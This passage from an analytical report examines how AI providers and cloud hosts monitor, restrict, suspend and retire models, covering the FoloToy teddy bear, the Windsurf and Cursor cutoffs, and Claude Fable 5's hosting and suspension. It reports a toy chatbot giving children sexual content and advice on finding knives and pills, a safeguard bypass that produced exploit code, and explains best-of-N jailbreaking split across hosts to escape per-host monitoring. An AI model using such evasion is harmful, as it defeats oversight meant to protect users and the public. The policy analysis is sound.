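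This measure treats every day of exposure as equally harmful, which is often wrong. Four days can be long enough for someone to act on bad medical advice, and a later rollback will not undo the result. For faults like that, it is more important to limit how many people receive a new version at first.

A provider can release updates in stages, but this only helps if it measures the right thing in the first group and is willing to stop. OpenAI tried the April version on a small group first, and their reactions encouraged it to continue. It has also given users more control over ChatGPT's tone because, as it admitted, one default personality cannot suit everyone. These controls may reduce complaints about style, but a user who enjoys flattery has little reason to turn it off.

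When a fault is already in the version everyone uses, however, developers get no protection from staying on that version, and each day's delay adds to their exposure. An integrated provider can replace the version for everyone within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, if it has a better one ready.

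## Developers who rent a model

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o to ChatGPT within about a day because it owned both the product and the model. A developer that rents the model through the API writes its own instructions for the model, chooses its audience and can switch to another provider. A talking teddy bear that a consumer group tested in November 2025 shows what can go wrong.

### What the bear told its testers

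The Singapore company FoloToy sold the bear, called Kumma, for $99. It ran on GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model through a web portal, including one from Mistral. The U.S. Public Interest Research Group Education Fund (PIRG) has published a yearly report on unsafe toys for about 30 years. Most of these reports concern small parts and careless manufacturing (FlowingData, 2025), but the report of 13 November 2025 also covered toys with built-in chatbots.

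Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* reports that PIRG tested three toys for children aged 3 to 12, although BABL AI's *Annual “Trouble in Toyland” Report Warns AI Toys Pose Growing Safety, Privacy* counts four. Kumma, the teddy bear, did worst. It explained bondage and teacher-student roleplay, then asked which would be the most fun to explore. The testers had brought up kink themselves, but according to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, they were surprised by how quickly the bear became more graphic and added sexual topics of its own. It also told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

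These answers came from more than one model. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* attributes the sexual material to GPT-4o and the advice about knives, pills and matches to the Mistral option. OpenAI could therefore address only part of what PIRG had found.

An answer about sex that is acceptable in a chatbot for adults may be unacceptable in a teddy bear. A host cannot always tell from requests who is asking. While explaining how to light a match, the bear called its listener "little buddy", which suggests that FoloToy had instructed the model to speak as if to a child. If FoloToy sent GPT-4o the same instructions, though, OpenAI's logs contained evidence that it was serving a children's product.

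### Suspension and return to sale

On Friday 14 November, the day after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise people under 18. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) dates the suspension to early the following week, still within a week of publication. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit.

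FoloToy resumed sales on Monday 24 November after a week-long audit, saying it had strengthened its content moderation and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. Landymore found that the bear's model menu now offered GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, and inferred that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. Neither company answered when he asked. But when AFP checked FoloToy's website that Thursday, it found that Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

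Both accounts rely on what FoloToy published, and both could be accurate. Coze might have supplied the default chatbot while the menu still listed GPT-5.1, and Landymore could not establish which model the bear used by default. His inference that FoloToy had regained access looks weaker because OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that the company's access remained revoked, although FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1.

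Landymore gives some possible explanations in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes, in which case the GPT-5.1 label was wrong. It could also have reached the model through an intermediary. Cen and colleagues recorded that ByteDance accesses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and requests sent through such a chain carry another company's credentials. It is only a guess that FoloToy did something similar, but if it did, suspending its own account would not have blocked its access.

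### What OpenAI could and could not control

| Power | OpenAI | FoloToy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | Received the requests to GPT-4o, but none of those to Mistral | Could see whatever passed through its cloud system |
| Setting safeguards | Trained refusals, and filters on its own models | Instructions, its own moderation and the menu of models |
| Changing the version | Could retire GPT-4o for all API customers | Could move the bear to a newer model at any time |
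| Withdrawing access | Could cut off its own models | Could stop selling the bear or change its supplier |
| Enforcing the terms | Could suspend the account | Had to follow OpenAI's terms only while it used OpenAI's models |

OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help prevent its services from harming minors. But the suspension came only after PIRG published its findings on the $99 toy, so PIRG seems to have noticed the problem before OpenAI, which hosted the model.

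Once OpenAI knew, it acted about as fast as it had with ChatGPT in April, though its remedy was much cruder than a rollback. OpenAI could switch off its model, but it could not rewrite FoloToy's instructions or take the bear off the market. FoloToy decided to do both, and also decided when the bear was safe enough to sell again.

A host can change which model version a developer's product uses without asking the developer. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to start automatically sending requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models on 1 December 2026. The developer's code would keep working, but the answers, cost and speed would change. OpenAI normally lets requests to a retired model fail instead, and it has scheduled GPT-5.1 for removal from the API on 1 April 2027. Either method would eventually have removed GPT-4o from the bear, but retiring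 the model in response to one faulty toy would have been drastic, because every other developer still using it would have had to switch too.

The suspension may not have made the bear safer, because FoloToy already offered Mistral, the model that produced the advice about knives and pills. A provider that cuts off a developer protects its own service and shows other customers that it is serious about its rules, but it gives up whatever influence it had over the product. It might do more good by keeping the developer as a customer on condition that the developer fixes the fault, as long as the provider can check the result.

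### Getting access with a credit card

In a March 2026 follow-up, PIRG researchers applied for developer accounts to see how a toy maker obtains a model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, Landymore reports. Only Anthropic asked what they meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on each of three platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) identifies the platforms as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

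Anthropic's questions did not prevent the experiment, but a provider that records the answers could use them later to decide which customers to watch. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, said that in the companies' place she would at least want a list of everyone who planned to make a product for children.

OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars anyone under 18. Even so, OpenAI allows several toy makers to put its models in children's products, and says those companies are responsible for keeping minors away from unsuitable content. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys for sale online whose makers claimed to use Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, as FoloToy's may have been, but any that are true would mean Google's ban failed to keep Gemini out of those toys.

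In the providers' defence, PIRG's imitation bears never reached a child, and a provider might examine a real product more closely as its traffic grew. Large customers seem to get more attention. In 2025 OpenAI announced a collaboration with Mattel, one of the largest toy makers, and it says it typically uses custom contracts to ensure that large partners comply with its terms. A small company that signs up with a credit card gets the standard terms and whatever monitoring the provider applies to everyone.

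### How providers enforce their policies

Outsiders know more about what providers forbid than about how they respond to violations. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* describes results from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers examined 10 leading AI model developers. All 10 published the uses they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Some providers may have become more open since then.

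OpenAI confirmed FoloToy's suspension and named the policy it had applied, but it did not explain how FoloToy could still advertise GPT-5.1 four months later. OpenAI told PIRG that it acts against developers when it determines that they have violated its policies. This gives parents very little information about how often OpenAI checks on developers, what it counts as a violation or how a developer regains access.

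Klyman lists sanctions short of a ban, such as limiting the number of requests a customer may send. He also explains the drawbacks of closer enforcement. To catch more violations, a provider may have to monitor its users more closely, which reduces their privacy, or make its model refuse more requests, including harmless ones like the hardware shop customer's question about drain cleaner.

Klyman points out that a provider may negotiate a private contract that allows one customer a use its public policy prohibits. Regulators may then believe that nobody is using the model in that way. A private contract can also be stricter than the public terms.

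Governments have mostly left these choices to the companies. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. China's 2023 rules go further and require providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use, for example by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

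Usage policies can also discourage the people most likely to find faults. To test whether a toy will talk about sex, a researcher has to ask for material that a policy may prohibit. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for one. PIRG wants toy makers to let outside researchers test their products before release, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Such testing would be easier if the toys' model providers promised not to suspend the testers.

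### Anthropic and Windsurf

A provider can use the same switch against a customer that has broken no rule. Windsurf makes a coding agent, a program that writes and reviews software at a user's request. It relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models, while Anthropic sold a competing agent, Claude Code.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision to end Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. In early May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, before either company had announced a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf that its access would end within five days. Some frustrated users left Windsurf for competitors.

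An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" in allocating its computing capacity. Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a conference that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He did not accuse Windsurf of misuse.

OpenAI never completed the purchase that had led Anthropic to end Windsurf's access. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and the AI company Cognition bought the rest of the company. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including Claude, and its default model was based on Claude.

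In January 2026, press reports suggested that Anthropic had also restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was itself a customer of Anthropic. So a provider can sometimes identify and block one user of another company's product. That ability would be valuable for stopping a dangerous user, and it works equally well against a competitor.

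### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. It would provide no new models in the meantime, including its forthcoming Astra model.

OpenAI could do this because its contract with Cursor included a change-of-control clause, which let it cancel within a limited time after someone bought Cursor. OpenAI said it had chosen the longest notice the contract allowed, which came to 76 days, compared with the five days Windsurf had.

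OpenAI justified the decision by citing the past conduct of Musk's companies. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI also said that Astra's capabilities made it more accountable for how customers used the model. It did not accuse Cursor of wrongdoing and described its team with respect.

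Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf the year before, but its co-founder Tom Brown said that it would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

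Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that under the planned cutoff, users could still have entered their own OpenAI API keys and kept the models for chat and agent tasks, though not for autocomplete, automations or cloud agents. They would then have paid OpenAI directly and accepted its terms. But the answers would still have appeared inside a SpaceX product, so it is unclear how far the cutoff alone would have protected OpenAI against distillation.

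On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models instead of ending it, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it set no new deadline. By the end of the month SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. On 2 December OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in Grok Build and added the GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

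Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams. OpenAI did not describe the protections in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they answer its original objection. Clubic repeats some unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch about commercial motives, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI.

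OpenAI's threat to withdraw access may have helped it get better terms, even though no user lost a model. The threat would have been just as useful for negotiating a better price, and because the contract is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the bargain concerned safety.

### The case for AI neutrality

Ramzanali and Rajan draw a general argument from the Windsurf case. Many developers depend on a few providers, and those providers increasingly sell products that compete with the developers'. A provider that can cut off any customer can therefore cut off a rival, or slow its service in ways that are harder to detect. They propose a neutrality rule modelled on the one that stops internet service providers from favouring some websites over others.

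One draft law would forbid a provider to discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between customers in similar circumstances in price, speed, reliability or access to models. The provider's own products would count as customers. A provider could still charge more for faster service if it offered that price openly. It would also have to publish its policies on denying service.

Another clause would stop providers from using confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app. This concerns the power to see how customers use the model as much as the power to withdraw access. A host that reads its logs for signs of abuse may also learn which features a coding tool's users want, and could build them into its own product.

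A serious objection to the claim that providers have this much power is that, if developers can change models easily, a provider that treats them badly will lose their business. Cursor's 5% figure supports this, and so does how quickly Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity. The market has also shifted quickly. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%.

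They answer that a provider can do lasting damage even if it leads the market only briefly. In the same estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of the spending in 2025, so a developer that loses one supplier has few others of similar size. Windsurf lost users even though it offered other models, and a start-up may not survive the months it takes to win users back.

The providers have mostly defended particular decisions without addressing a neutrality rule. Anthropic's argument about capacity has some force, because a company short of computing power has to turn someone away, but Kaplan's remark about OpenAI suggests that Anthropic chose whom to turn away based on rivalry. Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, called competition with API customers a "delicate question for all of the labs". OpenAI made the stronger case with Cursor, since it could point to a broken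 contract and an admission under oath. But the ban on distillation protects OpenAI's business as well as its safeguards, much as Google's compatibility terms for Android kept apps working and kept competitors out.

A neutrality rule would need to allow real enforcement, and Ramzanali and Rajan intend exceptions for sanctioned entities, illegal activity, fraud and security risks. Read literally, however, one clause in their draft means only that the law would not require providers to protect against malicious activity, when it should mean that the law would not prevent them from doing so. Better drafting would fix that, but legal uses that a provider has good reason to forbid would be harder to deal with.

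A toy that talks about sex might be such a case. OpenAI could probably still suspend its maker under the draft, because applying the same published term to every toy maker is not unjust discrimination. But if OpenAI suspended one toy maker and ignored the same fault in a partner's toy, the suspended company would have a reasonable complaint, and OpenAI would need records of how it had treated both.

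Cursor would be an even harder case, because OpenAI acted on a prediction that the new owner would break the terms, based on what the owner's other companies had done. A regulator could require a provider to wait for an actual breach, but with a model as capable as Astra, the breach might be the harm the provider was trying to prevent. If the regulator accepted predictions instead, almost any provider could make one about a competitor.

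## One model sold through several clouds

OpenAI and Anthropic could act directly against FoloToy, Cursor and Windsurf because those companies rented models straight from them. Many larger customers buy through a cloud company instead. They already rent its computers, and their lawyers and security staff have approved it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft sell Anthropic's Claude models this way. The choice of cloud can change who reads a customer's prompts, who investigates misuse and how long a model stays available, even when the model is the same.

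### Who runs Claude on each cloud

The company that bills a customer for a model may not be the one that runs it. AWS sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, its own service offering models from many providers, but it also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, Anthropic runs every Claude model, either on Microsoft's Azure computers or on Anthropic's own, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

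The table shows who does what for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, to which Anthropic applies extra safety rules.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Host | Who stores prompts and monitors abuse | Who handles requests for zero storage | Who sets retirement dates | Whose terms bind the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's platform, bought directly or through AWS or Google Cloud | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
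| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, together with Anthropic | AWS | AWS's and Anthropic's |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Anthropic or Google | Google | Anthropic's |

Foundry works much like Anthropic's own API, except that Microsoft bills the customer. When a Claude model runs on Azure, Anthropic keeps stored prompts there, including those its safety systems have flagged for its staff to review. It stores other data, such as safety scores and billing records, on its own systems. The Fable models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so a customer who picks one in Foundry sends requests to Anthropic.

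In the Google-managed version, Anthropic's commercial terms govern what customers may do, and Google uses its own abuse monitoring to check that they comply, as Google Cloud explains. On Bedrock, AWS looks for breaches of both its own rules and the model provider's. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may suspend customers who break the rules or don't answer its questions.

Customers cannot switch off Fable's real-time filters through any of these channels. On Bedrock, they can add AWS's own filters, called Guardrails. With approval, some customers can also arrange for nobody to store their prompts, but Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement if they misuse it.

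### How Bedrock keeps providers away from prompts

When a provider delivers a model to AWS, AWS copies the provider's software into a Model Deployment Account. Each provider has one such account in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns these accounts and providers cannot enter them, so providers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the model's answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Many companies chose Bedrock for this reason.

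The separation did not hold for Fable 5, which launched in June 2026. Anthropic required hosts to store all prompts and answers for 30 days and make them available for human review. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to turn on a setting that let AWS share this data with Anthropic. AWS warned them in its launch announcement that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

Customers objected strongly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes cloud security researcher Chris Farris, who argued that Bedrock's whole value came from its neutral position between companies and model providers. A German practitioner called the new rule a deal-breaker. A Reddit user who handled health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the privacy agreement that US law requires, since the existing agreement was with AWS. AWS had also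 made the setting available at launch without warning security teams.

Microsoft had similar doubts about Fable 5, a model it was selling. It reportedly limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the storage rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026).

AWS has since restored the separation. It still stores Fable prompts for up to 30 days, but its own staff now do the human review that Anthropic demands, and it no longer sends the content to Anthropic. According to the newer version of AWS's *Data retention*, each customer chooses how much storage and review to allow, and AWS blocks requests to any model that requires more. Fable 5 requires permission for human review, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 requires no storage. Turning on review to use Fable 5 doesn't give AWS permission to keep a customer's Opus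 4.8 prompts.

Anthropic has given up seeing Bedrock prompts but can still insist that somebody monitors them. This is a reasonable compromise if AWS's reviewers are as good as Anthropic's at recognising misuse of Claude. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they are. AWS does not say in its documentation on storage and abuse whether it tells Anthropic what its reviewers find, or whether Anthropic can check their work.

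### Which safeguards follow the model

AWS and Google receive Claude's trained behaviour with the weights, but someone has to install the runtime safeguards at each host. Anthropic addresses this by labelling some models, including all the Fable models, "Covered Models". According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the extra policies for these models, including the 30-day storage rule, "follow the model" onto every platform that offers it. Anthropic also says its usage policy and real-time filters apply to all traffic, even from customers it has exempted from the storage rule.

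The filters also cover Bedrock. When Fable 5 launched, AWS told customers that harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health would be answered by Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Foundry does not offer automatic switching on Anthropic's servers, so developers have to write code that sends blocked requests to another model. If a customer moves an application from Bedrock to Foundry, a prompt that used to get an answer could therefore return an error.

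Permission to do more with a model can also be limited to certain clouds. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which vets customers who use Claude for security work, "is not supported on Google Cloud", according to Google documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs. A security firm with Anthropic's approval may therefore have to use Claude through a different channel to benefit from it.

This information comes from the companies' own descriptions of their services. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved differently in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API, even though OpenAI ran both. To find out whether Claude is equally safe on every channel, someone would need to send the same requests through each one several times and compare the answers.

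The storage rule has a weakness that such a test would miss. Anthropic wants to keep prompts because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 versions succeeds is

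$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.95$$

A host that stores all 300 requests has a good chance of noticing them. If the attacker sends 100 through Anthropic's platform, 100 through Bedrock and 100 through Google, the attack is just as likely to succeed, but each host sees only a third of it. That may still be enough for a host to notice, although a patient attacker could use more accounts and send fewer requests from each. Anthropic can compare traffic from its own platform with traffic from Foundry because it hosts both. It would need AWS's help to include Bedrock, and neither company describes an exchange of warnings in its storage policies.

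### Storage under the customer's control

Anthropic has offered customers who dislike the storage rule an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It developed this with more than 100 companies, including some of the largest US banks, and planned to introduce it in stages from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons. They send any alerts to the customer's own staff to investigate, so Anthropic's employees do not have to read the data.

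Anthropic promises equivalent controls on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models without any storage. AWS says this exemption will last until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. According to The Stack, OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026 that lets customers store monitoring data on their own infrastructure.

If a thief with stolen login details or a dishonest employee uses a bank's account to run an attack, the bank will want to know, and its security team is probably better placed than Anthropic to find out what happened. But if the bank itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic reduces this risk by exempting only eligible organisations from storage, and its real-time filters still apply. It would still have less evidence if it wanted to enforce its usage policy against one of these customers.

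### OpenAI's models on Azure and Bedrock

A Foundry customer that switches from Claude to an OpenAI model stays on the same Microsoft service, but the host changes. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models itself. Microsoft says its systems and staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking Microsoft's Code of Conduct or other product terms. For Claude, Microsoft has told customers that they agree to Anthropic's terms and that Anthropic processes their data.

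Microsoft lets "managed" customers, generally larger ones with their own account team at Microsoft, apply for changes to this abuse monitoring. A hospital or law firm might apply because it cannot let outsiders read confidential records. Once Microsoft has approved a customer and turned off the storage of prompts for monitoring, the customer can confirm this in the Azure portal, where the "ContentLogging" setting will be "false". IntuitionLabs warns that if the setting doesn't appear, the monitoring is still active.

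A customer that gets this approval gives up a safeguard that might have caught misuse of its account. It may have good reasons, and may already monitor its employees closely. But Microsoft knows less about how that customer uses OpenAI's models, and a provider that relies on its host for information would also know less.

AWS monitors the use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock less closely than the use of Fable. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic flagged by its classifiers, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing. For Fable, AWS keeps all traffic, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS hosts both companies' models and shares prompts with neither, so the difference seems to come mainly from what each provider requires. AWS says it conducts human reviews only when a model's provider requires them.

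AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from even this limited storage. That makes some sense, because a customer who wanted to avoid monitoring could download those models and run them elsewhere.

### Who decides when a model retires

Anthropic's retirement dates apply to its own platform, to the versions it manages on AWS and Google Cloud, and to Foundry. Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own dates, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Customers who depend on an old version may therefore be able to keep it longer on one cloud than on another.

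AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises to keep any model launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026 available for at least 12 months. That covers Fable 5 until at least 9 June 2027, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* also promises at least six months' notice before access ends. Google gave customers six months' notice that it would retire Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* dates the announcement to 23 February 2026 and the shutdown to 23 August.

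Newer OpenAI models on Bedrock seem to work differently. For GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS sets no minimum period of its own and refers customers to OpenAI's notice periods, including their exceptions for safety or compliance. So OpenAI appears to have kept more influence over that model's retirement than Anthropic has over Fable 5's, even though AWS hosts both.

AWS's minimum period did not keep Fable 5 available in June 2026, though it looks like an obstacle for a provider that wants everyone to stop using a version after finding a serious fault in it.

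### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and only approved partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which sold Fable 5, then found a way to bypass the model's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's report reached the US government.

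On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order applying export controls to both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone.

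Anthropic disagreed with the government about the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat the comparison if they had the Amazon report.

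Anthropic could switch off its own platform and presumably also Fable 5 in Foundry, where it ran the model on its own infrastructure. On Bedrock, it had to ask AWS to cut off access. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notice in which AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The notice is timestamped 9:26pm Eastern, about four hours after Anthropic received the order, but AWS may have cut off access before or after posting it.

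The suspension also affected developers who used Fable 5 through Vercel's AI Gateway, which sells access to many companies' models. Vercel suspended the model for all its users and warned in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return.

It is less clear when Google Cloud and Foundry stopped offering Fable 5. On 30 June Anthropic listed both, along with AWS, among the services where it still had to restore access, so the model was unavailable on all three by then. Every major channel therefore seems to have stopped offering it, but the evidence doesn't show whether they all did so at the same hour.

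The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform on 1 July and promised to restore it on the three clouds as soon as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a developer who tested Bedrock that day found the model working again. Anthropic did not explain how it delivered the new filter to AWS.

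A model's provider and the cloud company hosting it can therefore withdraw it quickly if they cooperate. Neither company had to persuade customers to install anything, whereas Google would have had to persuade an Android phone maker. AWS's promise to keep the model for a year did not prevent the suspension.

The order allowed US citizens to continue using Fable 5, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users even on its own platform, so its only option was to withdraw the model from everyone. Separating them would have been even harder on Bedrock, because Anthropic doesn't see the prompts there and AWS manages the customers' accounts. A cloud reseller may know more than the provider about who its business customers are, but it may know no more about the employees and members of the public who use those customers' products.

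The order also made it easy for AWS to agree. AWS would have risked breaking the law by continuing to serve foreign customers, and nobody could accuse it of abandoning them for commercial reasons. Anthropic's position would be weaker if it wanted to withdraw a model because of its own safety concerns and AWS thought the danger was exaggerated. AWS would hold a working copy and have customers relying on its minimum period, and the outcome would depend on a contract between the two companies that outsiders cannot read.

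## Partners that build their own products

AWS sells Claude under Anthropic's name, and its customers build the finished products. Microsoft and Apple put another company's AI into their own products, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants and Apple's Siri. Both are large enough to negotiate terms that a small customer, such as a toy maker signing up with a credit card, could not get. Microsoft has long-term rights to OpenAI's models, and Apple says it used outputs from Google's Gemini to refine its own models.

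### What Microsoft's licence covers

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. GeekWire reports that he described Microsoft as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so in return he wanted access to the technology the partnership produced, and he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own expertise. In an April 2022 email, he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM's early personal computers ran on Microsoft's software, which Microsoft then sold to IBM's competitors.

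OpenAI and Microsoft have published summaries of their agreement but not the contract. They changed the terms in October 2025 and again on 27 April 2026 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as AI that can do most economically valuable thinking tasks at least as well as a person.

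| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until an expert panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, with a total cap |
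| Safety terms in the announcement | "Appropriate safety guardrails" for models made after AGI | None |

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune, this gave OpenAI a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. The October agreement required an independent panel to verify any declaration and extended Microsoft's licence beyond AGI, so OpenAI gave up the closest thing it had to a power to cut off Microsoft's access.

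OpenAI (2025) also separates its models from its research, meaning the confidential methods it uses to develop them. Microsoft's rights to the research were to end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. But the research excludes the models' weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning them, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. It therefore has rights to what it needs to run a released model and change its behaviour. Models that OpenAI intends only for its own use count as research, so Microsoft's rights to those could end sooner.

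The agreement restricted OpenAI too. The October announcement said OpenAI was "now able" to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which implies that it previously was not. A developer that uses a model through the API has no such influence over what the provider releases.

The companies have said very little publicly about safety duties. They did not explain in October what the "appropriate" guardrails were or who would judge them. They said that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to computing-power thresholds, but these were far above what the leading models of the time needed and so were unlikely to restrict Microsoft soon. Microsoft does not mention guardrails, thresholds or the panel in its announcement of the April 2026 terms, and outsiders cannot tell whether the October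 provisions still apply. The full contract may contain more safety terms than either announcement.

OpenAI has limited control over its models in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft hosts the models on Azure, so OpenAI knows how people use Copilot only if Microsoft tells it. OpenAI's training sets a model's initial behaviour, but Microsoft adds its own filters and can fine-tune the model further. OpenAI can offer a newer version but cannot install it in a Microsoft product. The public terms include no way for OpenAI to withdraw the licence before 2032, although the contract presumably covers serious breaches.

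### The joint safety board

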